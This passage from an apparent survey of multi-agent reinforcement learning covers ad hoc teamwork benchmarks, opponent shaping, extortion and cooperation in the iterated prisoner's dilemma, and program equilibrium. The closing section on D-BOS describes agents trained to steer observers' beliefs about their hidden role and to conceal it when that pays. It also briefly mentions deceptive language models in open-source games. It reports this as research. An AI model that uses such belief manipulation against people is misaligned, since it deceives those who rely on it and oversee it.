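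Learners can also converge without modeling each other. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove that in any cooperative game, a large enough entropy bonus makes learning converge to the same joint policy from every starting point. The bonus, a common addition to PPO, rewards a policy for staying random. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and separately adjustable action probabilities for every history.

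In one example, two players each choose among three actions. They score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Ordinary self-play settles on the first or the second action, so pairs from different runs score either 2 or −2. When the weight of the entropy bonus exceeds about 1.1, every run learns the same policy. Just above this threshold, each player chooses the third action about 45% of the time and each of the other two about 27% of the time. If the players always take their most probable action after training, they choose the third and score 1.

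In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues trained plain independent PPO with a recurrent network and an entropy bonus weighted at 0.05. Agents from different runs scored almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves, and better than agents trained with off-belief learning or any earlier specialised method. So agents from separate runs can learn compatible policies without explicit beliefs about their partners, even in the game where such beliefs seem most important. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, the runs converged to the same policy only when the entropy bonus was so large that the policy played extremely badly.

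## Cooperation with unfamiliar teammates

Forkel and colleagues paired Hanabi agents from different training runs. These agents had never played together, but the same algorithm had trained all of them. An agent that has to work with a person, or with a robot from another manufacturer, cannot rely on a shared training algorithm. Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates the agent has never trained with. Agents usually prepare for it by practising with many different teammates. The agent might then keep an explicit belief about each new teammate, or a recurrent policy's memory might be enough.

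### What it is worth to know a teammate

Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The team usually earns 20 points per dish. The best response depends on the partner. For example, a partner who only carries onions needs someone else to plate and deliver the soup.

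Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, trained five types of partner by rewarding different behaviour, along with a best response to each type. Their agent watches its partner for a fixed period, guesses the type, and then uses the matching policy for the rest of the episode. These are average returns over five seeds in three kitchens:

| Ego agent | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
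|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the partner's type | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| Infers the type by Bayes' rule | 119 | 201 | 134 |
| Uses one policy with every partner | 46 | 190 | 44 |

Knowing the teammate's type multiplies the return by about four in two of the kitchens, but raises it by less than 50% in Asymmetric Advantages. Inference recovers only part of this gain, mainly for reasons other than wrong guesses. In Cramped Room, a simple classifier identified the right type 96% of the time, but the return was only 130. At that accuracy, the return should have been about 182 if the agent had used its chosen policy from the first step. Most of the shortfall presumably comes from the observation period, before the agent has chosen a policy.

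### How researchers score ad hoc teamwork

The agent in that experiment had a ready-made response to every type it could meet. A full test of ad hoc teamwork withholds the test teammates:

1. The researchers build a training population of teammates.
2. The ego agent learns by playing with teammates drawn from this population.
3. The researchers fix the agent's networks and pair it with held-out teammates. It can now adapt only through its memory or its belief.
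4. They divide its return with each teammate by the return of a best response to that teammate, and average the results.

If $E$ is the set of held-out teammates and $J(\pi, \pi_j)$ is the expected team return when the ego agent follows $\pi$ and its teammate follows $\pi_j$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j \in E} \frac{J(\pi, \pi_j)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_j), \pi_j)}$$

A weak teammate would make every ego agent look bad if the agent's points were not divided by the most that any agent could earn with that teammate. An agent that earns 40 points when the most possible with its teammate is 50 scores 0.8, while one that earns 80 out of a possible 200 scores only 0.4.

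Exact best responses are usually too hard to compute. *JaxAHT* estimates most of them by training a PPO agent with each teammate alone for 10 million steps, then pairing every teammate with every trained agent and taking the highest return for each teammate. Agents trained with varied teammates sometimes did better than the estimated best response, probably because a difficult teammate is hard to learn from in isolation. The benchmark then raised its estimates to the best return observed. Any estimate that is still too low inflates the scores with that teammate and gives the teammate too much weight in the average.

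### Explicit models against memory

The *JaxAHT* benchmark, from September 2026, is the most careful comparison so far between explicitly modeling teammates and relying on memory alone. It tests LIAM and MeLIBA, which both learn a latent variable for the teammate, against plain PPO. All three agents share the same recurrent architecture, so the PPO agent also has memory.

The agents played five tasks: level-based foraging on a 7-by-7 and a 12-by-12 grid, Overcooked in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and Mini Hanabi, which has three colours and three ranks. They trained with partners from two kinds of population. Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains teams from different random seeds and keeps copies from several stages of training, so its partners vary in skill. CoMeDi trains partners one after another to do well with copies of themselves and badly with earlier partners, which produces more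 varied conventions.

The held-out teammates included hand-written programs, agents trained with several algorithms and, in foraging and Overcooked, policies derived from human play. Some of the hand-written foragers eat the food in a fixed order, and others wait for their teammate to take a position. Some of the cooks handle only onions or only plates.

For each method and task, the benchmark tested up to 140 combinations of settings, with 7 million training steps per combination (15 million in Coordination Ring). It chose the best combination using a separate set of validation teammates. The final agents trained for 30 million steps (60 million in Coordination Ring), with five seeds each. The settings made a large difference to returns, so a new method can easily look good when compared with a poorly tuned one.

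MeLIBA clearly beat plain PPO and LIAM in Overcooked, and LIAM also beat PPO in the Cramped Room layout. According to the main text, MeLIBA led in Overcooked with both training populations, but the results caption links the benefit to the more diverse CoMeDi population. In foraging, all three methods performed similarly, with the two explicit models, MeLIBA and LIAM, slightly behind PPO. In Mini Hanabi, both explicit models earned markedly less than PPO.

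LIAM had earlier outperformed a recurrent policy in foraging, but Papoudakis and colleagues tested it with the same ten policies it had trained on, so the benchmark's result is better evidence about cooperation with unfamiliar teammates.

According to the benchmark, a partner model helps in Overcooked because the game requires complementary roles, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to the next. A policy without an explicit representation of the partner struggles to learn all these responses. Where memory is enough, a model can hurt because the extra prediction objective adds nothing and may interfere with learning to earn reward.

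Nobody has tested this explanation. The games differ in many ways besides roles, including what the agents can see and how far ahead they must plan. A proper test would vary how much roles matter within one game. The suggested interference is also hard to explain, because in the original designs of LIAM and MeLIBA the prediction loss trains an encoder that shares no weights with the policy. The loss could disturb the policy only by changing the policy's input during training.

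MeLIBA's lead over LIAM doesn't show that representing uncertainty helps, either. MeLIBA supplies a standard deviation and LIAM doesn't, but MeLIBA also models the other agent's mental state and predicts further ahead. The comparison did not include a version of MeLIBA without the standard deviation.

### Memory that comes to encode a partner

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, examined the memory of a recurrent agent trained with PPO only to produce soup. Each partner could prepare ingredients or serve, and partners differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions in each job. The agent could not see these waiting times, but it had an extra action for setting its partner's job. To produce the most soup, it had to find out which job suited the partner.

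The waiting times came from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 during testing. In five kitchens, the agent outperformed both a policy without memory and a recurrent policy trained with a single partner. It also tended to leave partners longer on the job they did faster.

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested what the memory contained by training linear probes, which are single-layer networks that try to predict the partner's speed from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random data. Their accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner, and rose most for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign those partners' jobs. Accuracy was significantly lower for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs.

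The agents that could not assign jobs encoded less about their partners than agents that had trained with only one partner. A single-partner agent never needed to tell partners apart, so its memory must have contained some information about their speed anyway. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is present, and the policy may not use it. The comparison also includes few networks, because the researchers kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen and condition.

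The agent's behaviour is better evidence that it uses its beliefs about its partner. A separate experiment switched partners halfway through a 600-step episode, from one that was fast at preparing ingredients to one that was fast at serving. The agent moved the new partner to serving, and soup production recovered. Half of the agent's training episodes had included a switch, so it had practised this kind of adaptation.

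When the ego agent could act more often, it learned a policy that did not depend on its partner's abilities. This fits the Bellman equation for beliefs, in which information about a partner has value only if it can change what the agent does.

Even "blind" agents, which perceived only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding, adapted to partners that differed in how often they acted at random. With six new partners, the blind recurrent agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for a policy without memory. Memory can therefore support adaptation with very little information, but the results don't establish that the agents modeled their partners in detail. An agent could do well with a rule such as preparing the ingredients itself whenever it comes away from the pot empty-handed.

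*JaxAHT* cites this work to suggest that explicit teammate models did not help in foraging and Mini Hanabi because recurrent agents may model their teammates on their own when the task requires it. By the same reasoning, plain PPO should have done well in Overcooked, where Mon-Williams and colleagues found agents forming such models, but it did worse than MeLIBA. One possible reason is that the benchmark's teammates differ in their whole way of playing, while partners in the memory experiments differed only in two speeds or one error rate, and the agent in the main experiment could switch their jobs with a single action.

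### A belief over learned strategies

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* tests an explicit belief with people as well as programs. Its agent, TALENTS, gives a weight $w_c$ to each of its $K$ clusters of training partners. After the partner takes action $a_j$ in situation $o$, the weights change in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\; p(a_j \mid z_c, o)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

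Here $p(a_j \mid z_c, o)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the action given the cluster's centre $z_c$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is Bayes' rule. TALENTS uses $\eta = 0.2$, so five similar actions count about as much as one would under Bayes' rule. It also uses $\alpha = 0.4$, which spreads 40% of the total weight evenly across the clusters after every action. With 11 clusters, this keeps every weight between 0.036 and 0.64, which serves the same purpose as the minimum probability in ESL. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version with $\alpha = 0$ failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half.

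TALENTS keeps a distribution over clusters but gives its policy only the cluster with the highest weight. It therefore acts on a point estimate, as the hunter did when it chose stag at a belief of 0.6.

The closest baseline is GAMMA, which also trains with partners generated by a VAE but does not assign them to clusters. The second baseline is a plain agent trained directly with the original population. The next table gives average scores with 12 held-out partners in a longer, more complicated version of Overcooked. "Preference" partners were trained with rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as washing plates, as were the held-out partners.

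| Kitchen | Training population | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | FCP | 710 | 617 | 427 |
| Open | Preference | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | FCP | 636 | 538 | 366 |
| Hallway | Preference | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | FCP | 596 | 395 | 289 |
| Ring | Preference | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | FCP | 34 | 38 | 56 |
| Forced Coordination | Preference | 57 | 48 | 79 |

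TALENTS usually did best, but the plain agent beat it in Forced Coordination, where the layout clearly divides the work between the cooks. Many of the generated partners there were too incompetent for the team to earn much reward, so TALENTS had little to learn from. Its training schedule worsened this by favouring the partners with whom it did badly.

It is unclear whether the belief is responsible for the gains elsewhere. With a single cluster, the agent has nothing to infer, and it scored 651 in the Open kitchen. It scored 866 with 11 clusters, the number chosen by a standard clustering measure, but only 620 with four and 649 with 16, so a belief over more strategies did not reliably help. Changing the number of clusters also changes which partners the agent practises with, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

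In an online study, 119 participants each played a four-minute game with each of TALENTS, GAMMA and the plain agent. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others, and participants rated TALENTS above the plain agent for fluency and trust. TALENTS had never trained on human data. These results are encouraging for the method as a whole, but the study did not test TALENTS without the belief, so they don't isolate the belief's effect.

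### Memory that does not adapt

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in-context reinforcement learning, a more ambitious use of memory in which a sequence model reads a record of past episodes and is supposed to improve from it without any change to its weights. One method, algorithm distillation, trains the model to imitate a PPO agent throughout that agent's training, so that it may learn to improve in the same way. Another, the decision-pretrained transformer, learns to predict what the fully trained agent would do.

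The training data came from games with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners were hand-written programs, which chose different actions from the training partners in more than half of the sampled situations. Each ego agent played 100 episodes with each test partner in a version of Overcooked where the cooks see only a 5-by-5 area and a wrong delivery loses 20 points.

Over six familiar kitchens, algorithm distillation averaged 8.1 points an episode and the decision-pretrained transformer averaged 7.4, the same as a random agent. These averages are a little misleading because both methods beat the random agent in five of the six kitchens, mostly by small margins. In the sixth they lost 8 and 16 points an episode, presumably through wrong deliveries, while the random agent broke even. Much of the positive score came from the most capable partners, who in most kitchens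 earned about 40 points even with a random teammate.

Returns hardly rose over the 100 episodes, which is the clearer failure. Showing the models their teammate's actions did not change this, nor did using larger models, replacing the transformer with a recurrent network, or training directly for higher returns. Lengthening the record from about 5 episodes to 100 helped somewhat in some kitchens, but not enough to change the result in the hardest. With new partners from the same training algorithms, scores were moderately better but adaptation was still weak, so the unfamiliar style of the hand-written partners cannot fully explain the failure.

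Jing and colleagues conclude that these models fail to infer the partner's policy, and they recommend explicit inference modules. They did not test such a module, so their experiment does not show that an explicit belief would have done better. All their agents also learned from recorded games, whereas the recurrent agents in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiments learned by playing. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot try out a way of testing its partner and see whether it helps. The scores are also raw returns, so an average of zero with the least capable partners could mean that the ego agent played badly or that hardly any agent could have earned more.

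### The training population as a prior

The training population determines what an agent expects before it has seen a new teammate do anything. If the agent practises equally often with $N$ policies, and $n_\theta$ of them behave like type $\theta$, training rewards it for acting as if

$$b_0(\theta) = \frac{n_\theta}{N}$$

This holds for a recurrent policy as much as for one with an explicit belief, since both learn which responses earn high reward with the partners they train with. Suppose the stag hunter trains with six partners of the stag type and four of the hare type. Its prior for the stag type is 0.6, and if it can observe its partner without losing reward, it should open with hare. Adding ten more copies of the stag type introduces no new behaviour, but it raises the prior to 0.8, so the hunter should now open with stag when it meets an unfamiliar partner.

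Training populations often give some kinds of partner more weight by accident. The FCP population for TALENTS consisted of 24 policies, made up of eight fully trained ones and two earlier checkpoints of each. An agent that trains with all of them equally often learns to expect a partly trained partner two thirds of the time.

The training population also limits which partner behaviours the agent can recognise. If the hunter's new partner alternates between stag and hare, the belief settles on the hare type, because each choice of hare is stronger evidence than each choice of stag. The hunter then collects 3 a round, whereas a hunter that recognised the pattern would alternate too and average 3.5. A recurrent policy could in principle represent the pattern, but training with these two types does not reward it for learning the right response.

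The results for TALENTS show how much the training population can matter. In the Ring kitchen, replacing FCP partners with preference partners, which more closely resembled the test partners, raised the plain agent's score from 289 to 640, close to the 648 that TALENTS scored. In the Open kitchen, the same change raised the plain agent's score only from 427 to 470, so a suitable population is not always a substitute for a belief about the partner.

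*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that its agent depends on training data, but argues that, with a completely new partner, the agent will do no worse than a best response to the closest strategy it knows. The mathematical guarantee behind this argument is weaker, because it bounds the error in predicting the partner's actions, not the reward the team loses. A small prediction error can still lose the team a lot of reward if it leads each cook to wait for the other to deliver.

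Designers therefore try to build populations that cover more behaviour. BRDiv rewards each training partner for doing well with its own best response and badly with the best responses to the other partners. This pushes the partners towards incompatible conventions, but a partner can also meet the goal by sabotaging anyone it does not recognise. Training with such a partner prepares an agent poorly for real teammates. CoMeDi discourages sabotage by also training partners to cooperate from situations in which two conventions have become mixed. ROTATE adds partners during the ego agent's training, looking for those with whom the agent falls furthest short of a best response.

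In the *JaxAHT* benchmark, no method for producing teammates was best on every task. ROTATE, CoMeDi and the much simpler FCP were the strongest overall, and each was best on at least one task. COLE, which concentrates on the partners that are hardest to cooperate with, was often the weakest. It did best with teammates trained by ordinary independent PPO, probably because its own population contained mostly conventions that such training would also find.

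## Cooperation and exploitation between self-interested agents

The held-out teammates in ad hoc teamwork shared the ego agent's reward and did not learn during the test. Many co-players have their own interests and adapt as they play, so the ego agent's actions affect both the reward in the current round and what the co-player expects and does later. The ego agent can use this influence to exploit the co-player or to lead it towards cooperation, and the co-player may be trying to do the same.

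### Steering a co-player from one interaction to the next

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, describe LILI, an agent that learns how its own behaviour changes its co-player's. LILI assumes that the co-player keeps to one strategy during an interaction, such as a single shot in air hockey, and may change it before the next. An encoder $f$ takes the record $\tau^k$ of interaction $k$ and predicts the latent strategy that the co-player will use next:

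$$z^{k+1} = f(\tau^k)$$

A decoder has to predict the states and rewards of the next interaction from $z^{k+1}$. The encoder therefore learns whatever about the co-player affects the ego agent, without modelling each of the co-player's actions. The policy takes $z$ as an input and maximises the reward summed over many interactions, where $R(\tau^k)$ is the reward from interaction $k$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k R(\tau^k)\Big]$$

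The ego agent may gain by accepting less reward now for a more favourable co-player later, because its actions affect $\tau^k$, and $z^{k+1}$ depends on $\tau^k$. Suppose the stag hunter's partner always repeats the hunter's last choice, which was hare. An agent that maximises each interaction separately always hunts hare and gets 3 each time. If it always hunts stag instead, it gets nothing the first time and 4 in every later interaction. Its total discounted reward is then higher if $\gamma$ exceeds 3/4. A planner would need a model of the partner's reasoning to find this out in advance, but LILI can learn the pattern from experience.

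LILI outperformed the alternatives in several simulated tasks, including driving, and in air hockey between real robots, where it blocked 91% of shots, compared with 44% for soft actor-critic, a standard single-agent algorithm. However, the encoder outputs a single vector, so LILI acts on a point estimate and has no measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The method is also too brittle to rely on with people, and it works only if the co-player changes its strategy predictably, which may not be true of a co-player that is itself training a neural network.

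A follow-up, *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2022), uses the same kind of model to reduce non-stationarity. It rewards the ego agent for leading its co-player to settle on one strategy. This makes the co-player easier to learn about, although it may settle on a bad strategy.

### Anticipating how a co-player learns

When the co-player is another reinforcement learner, the ego agent can try to influence how its policy changes during training. This is called opponent shaping. The best-known method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), assumes that the co-player is about to change its network parameters $\theta_j$ by a step $\Delta\theta_j$. The ego agent then adjusts its own parameters $\theta_i$ to do well after that step:

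$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i(\theta_i,\ \theta_j + \Delta\theta_j)$$

Here $V_i$ is the ego agent's expected return. The co-player learns from games against the ego agent, so the co-player's step depends on $\theta_i$. The gradient therefore includes the ego agent's influence on what the co-player learns.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that this approach needs an assumption about the co-player's learning rule, usually that the co-player does not anticipate anyone else's learning. If both agents use the method, both make a false assumption. Other methods avoid the assumption by letting the ego agent learn over a long period that covers many of the co-player's updates. But these methods require deciding in advance which agents learn quickly and naively, and which learn slowly and shape the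 others' learning.

Weis and colleagues propose that neither device is necessary. An agent that must work out whom it is playing and adapt during a game already behaves like a fast learner. Updates to its network parameters, which happen only between games, can meanwhile train it to exploit the same kind of adaptation in others.

### The experiment with unlabelled co-players

This idea was tested by training agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

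Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, its co-player followed a fixed policy made up of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of co-player it had.

Cooperating with a fixed co-player benefits an agent only if it makes the co-player sufficiently more likely to cooperate in return. In the simpler case of a co-player that reacts only to the agent's last move, each act of cooperation loses the agent 1 point, so it must raise the chance of getting 2 points back by more than one half. If the co-player's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are both random, only one co-player in eight meets this condition. Defection is therefore usually right, but an agent that never checks how its co-player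 responds to cooperation will miss the exceptions.

Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm that they used for independent learning. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a recurrent network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. It starts from 200,000 recorded games between random fixed policies. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value $\hat Q$ of each action $a$ after history $h$. It then shifts the network's prediction $p$ of its own behaviour towards the better action:

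$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the shift. The network later trains on the resulting games, so the improved behaviour becomes its new prediction. In both algorithms, anything the agent infers about the co-player has to be held in the memory of its recurrent network, because neither algorithm keeps an explicit belief about the co-player.

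With both algorithms, learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training destroyed this result:

| Co-players in training | What the agent is told | How two learners end up |
|---|---|---|
| Half learners, half fixed policies | Nothing | Cooperating |
| Half learners, half fixed policies | The fixed policy's parameters, or that the co-player is a learner | Defecting |
| Only another learner | Nothing | Defecting |

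These results come from ten training runs per condition. An agent with more information about its co-player ended up with a worse outcome. This can happen because the information changes what both agents learn to do. A single decision-maker who could ignore the information could not end up worse off for having it.

### From inference to cooperation

The proposed explanation depends on extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Suppose a player never cooperates after the co-player defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after the co-player cooperates. Each time the co-player cooperates, it loses 1 point and gets back 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, so it does best by always cooperating. It then earns 0.2 a round, while the extorter earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, more than either would get from mutual cooperation. Extortion works only on a co-player that adapts, and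 one that always defects gives the extorter nothing.

To test the explanation in stages, Weis and colleagues first trained a PPI agent only against fixed policies, then tried it against particular ones. Within a single game, the agent identified its co-player's policy and moved to the best response. Training against varied co-players therefore produced an agent that learns during play without any change to its network.

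They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation the frozen agent's best response while cooperating less itself. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 a round, more than its victim but slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, perhaps because it was better at extortion or because its victim was easier to exploit. No extorter can average more than 1.5 against a co-player that could get 0 by defecting.

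Finally, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. If both followed the 60% rule, each would cooperate only 60% as often as the other, and they would end in mutual defection. But these agents also adapt. An agent facing an extorter gains more than it loses by cooperating more, so each has a reason to become more cooperative. The PPI agents became more cooperative both within games and from one stage of training to the next. The A2C agents also began to cooperate, but in some of the five runs they later fell back to defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

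In the full experiment, agents of both kinds tried early in training to extort each other at the start of a game, and cooperation rose as the game went on. They mostly defected once they had identified a fixed policy that did not reward cooperation. A2C agents settled on cooperation in this experiment but not reliably in the two-agent test, so continuing to play against fixed policies may help keep cooperation stable.

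The explanation also accounts for the two failures. An agent that knows a fixed co-player's parameters can play the best response from the first round, so it does not need to learn during the game. If it also knows when it faces a learner, it can develop a separate policy for that case, which need not be affected by what it learns from fixed co-players. Its games against learners are then much like those of an agent that trains only with another learner. In both cases, neither agent adapts during the game in a way that would make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

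Another explanation fits the same results. Without labels, a learner may be mistaken for a fixed policy that rewards cooperation, and it can gain by behaving like one. Its co-player then has a reason to cooperate, but this reason also disappears once learners are labelled. The staged tests show that extortion can lead to cooperation, but not how much of the cooperation in the mixed population comes from it. An experiment that labelled only the fixed co-players, or gave labels that were sometimes wrong, would help distinguish the two explanations.

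### How far the result reaches

Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary training against varied co-players is a scalable way to produce cooperation, including in agents built on large pretrained models, which already learn from context. Their experiments use small networks and cover only one game, in which two players each choose between two actions. Each player sees every move, and it is obvious which moves are cooperative. In a richer environment, an agent first has to work out whether its co-player was cooperating, and accidents can make cooperation look like defection.

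Larger tasks also make it harder to get agents to adapt within an episode. The sequence models that Jing and colleagues tested in Overcooked hardly improved over 100 episodes with the same partner. If agents do not learn during play, nobody can extort them, and the later steps of the mechanism do not occur. With more than two players, an agent that withholds cooperation to punish one co-player may also punish the others.

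The choice of fixed co-players probably matters as well. Some random policies reward cooperation and many do not, so the agents have a reason to find out which kind they face. If every fixed co-player always defected, the agents would have no such reason, because defection would be the best response to all of them. Weis and colleagues tested removing the fixed co-players but did not otherwise vary them or change the half-and-half split.

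Training with PPI provably has a possible resting point, called a predictive equilibrium. At such a point, each agent's network predicts the games as well as it can, given that its own predictions affect how the games go. One version of the proof requires only that small changes to the network no longer help, and another lets agents randomise over networks. The proofs don't show that training reaches such a point or that the agents cooperate there.

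### Agents that can read each other's policies

Although a label removed cooperation in that experiment, game theory shows that full knowledge of a co-player's policy can make cooperation possible. In a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's source code before choosing an action. Two such programs can cooperate even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

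In games where players submit programs that can read each other's code, the simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one switches to a different program, the other player's program defects. This rule is brittle because adding a space to one program's code could turn cooperation into defection. Lin and colleagues discuss a more robust program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

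Two FairBots seem to face a circular problem, since each is waiting for proof about the other. A result in mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, resolves it. Let $P$ be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate, and let $\Box P$ mean that $P$ is provable. If $P$ is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so $P$ is true. The programs can prove this conditional statement, $\Box P \to P$, by reading each other's code. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove such a conditional can also prove $P$ itself:

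$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

When two FairBots play each other, a proof that they both cooperate exists, so both find it and cooperate. If the other program would defect against FairBot, there is no proof that it cooperates (assuming the proof system proves only true statements), so FairBot defects too. No program can therefore exploit FairBot, and if both players use it, neither can gain by switching to another program.

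Transparency supports cooperation here because each program's action depends on the other player's whole policy. A player that submits a program designed to defect loses the other's cooperation before it can profit. The labels in Weis and colleagues' experiment gave the agent more information about its co-player without making the co-player any more responsive to the agent. A fixed co-player acted on the previous round's moves and never saw the agent's policy. The label for a learner was a row of zeros, which identified it as a learner but did not show how it would play.

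In both cases, cooperation requires a co-player whose behaviour depends in the right way on the ego agent's behaviour. Programs can achieve this by inspecting code. Agents that cannot see each other's policies must instead watch each other's actions and adapt. In the experiment, the labels removed their reason to adapt.

Neural networks are poorly suited to program equilibrium because a policy may have millions of parameters, and reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of parameters without changing the behaviour. Lin and colleagues therefore have a language model write policies as source code. Their method, programmatic iterated best response, alternates between the players. On each turn, the language model reads the other player's program, writes a response, and revises it using error messages and the results of test games.

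The method quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games where both players receive the same payoff, including a penalty game like the one Chalkiadakis and Boutilier used. In a cooperative version of level-based foraging, results varied widely and got worse late in the process. The method returned the programs from step 16, the best it had found.

None of these tasks was a social dilemma, so the experiments don't show that self-interested agents would cooperate after reading each other's code. The current design makes such cooperation unlikely, because the language model reads the co-player's program but writes a program that does not read anything during the game. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a program whose action is already fixed is to defect. To reach a program equilibrium, the language model would have to write programs that inspect their co-players,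 as FairBot does. The method also keeps the pair of programs with the highest total reward, a criterion that self-interested players would have no reason to accept.

Cooperation that relies on reading a co-player's code faces more general obstacles. No procedure can determine the behaviour of every possible program, so a player will sometimes be unable to prove what a co-player will do. Players also need assurance that the code they read is the code that will run. Transparency can make threats as well as promises more effective, and Lin and colleagues cite work in which the ability to simulate a co-player leaves players worse off because of such threats. They also cite a study of language models in open-source games that found both cooperative and deceptive behaviour.

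### Cooperating with a similar agent

An agent may be able to predict a co-player similar to itself without reading any code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that hold beliefs about their own future actions as well as other agents'. PPI is a practical approximation of such an agent.

An agent that holds a single belief about both players can treat their actions as correlated. Suppose it thinks its co-player will make the same choice as it does with probability $s$. With the payoffs from Weis and colleagues' game, it expects $2s - 1$ from cooperating and $2(1-s)$ from defecting. Cooperation looks better whenever $s$ is above 3/4, so an agent facing an exact copy of itself, where $s = 1$, should cooperate.

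This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. According to causal decision theory, the agent should treat the copy's action as fixed, in which case defecting earns 1 point more whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own action as evidence about the outcome and recommends the action that indicates the best one. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

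Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with beliefs about each other, including how similar the others are to themselves, approach a form of equilibrium in which each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs. Like Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the result requires that no agent's prior rules out the truth, and Nachbar showed that this condition is hard to satisfy. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents that satisfy it, with a prior that covers every computable universe and favours simpler ones, but no real computer could run these agents.

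Similarity between agents does not seem to explain the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma experiment. A2C agents, which do not predict their co-players, also learned to cooperate. Two PPI agents defected when they trained only with each other, even though they had the same design and predicted their own actions.

### Shaping what others believe about the ego agent

Agents that cannot see each other's policies still draw conclusions from each other's actions, and an agent can take this into account when it plans. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) studies games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. Its method, D-BOS, estimates what each observer believes about an agent's role and trains the agent to influence that belief.

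Let $b_t^z$ be the probability that an observer gives to role $z$, and let $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, z)$ be the probability that a player with that role would take action $a_t$. Bayes' rule can then be written with the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$b_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\ell_t + \log b_t\big), \qquad \ell_t^z = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, z)$$

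Written this way, the update shows how a small change in the ego agent's parameters $\theta$ would change the observer's belief. D-BOS applies the update $k$ times in a row, using the actions the agent took. A separate network, the belief critic, estimates the ego agent's future return $V$ from its observation and the observers' resulting beliefs. D-BOS then backpropagates through the updates to find the gradient of $V$ with respect to $\theta$, and adds it to the ordinary PPO update.

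With one observer and two roles, the gradient has a simple form. If $b$ is the observer's final belief in the ego agent's true role, the effect through the belief is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial b}\; b(1-b) \sum_{s=t}^{t+k-1} \nabla_\theta \big[\ell_s^{\text{true}} - \ell_s^{\text{other}}\big]$$

The sum is the direction that makes the agent's actions more typical of its true role. The agent learns to reveal its role if being recognised by the observer raises its return ($\partial V/\partial b$ is positive) and to hide it if recognition lowers its return ($\partial V/\partial b$ is negative), so nobody has to decide in advance whether it should deceive.

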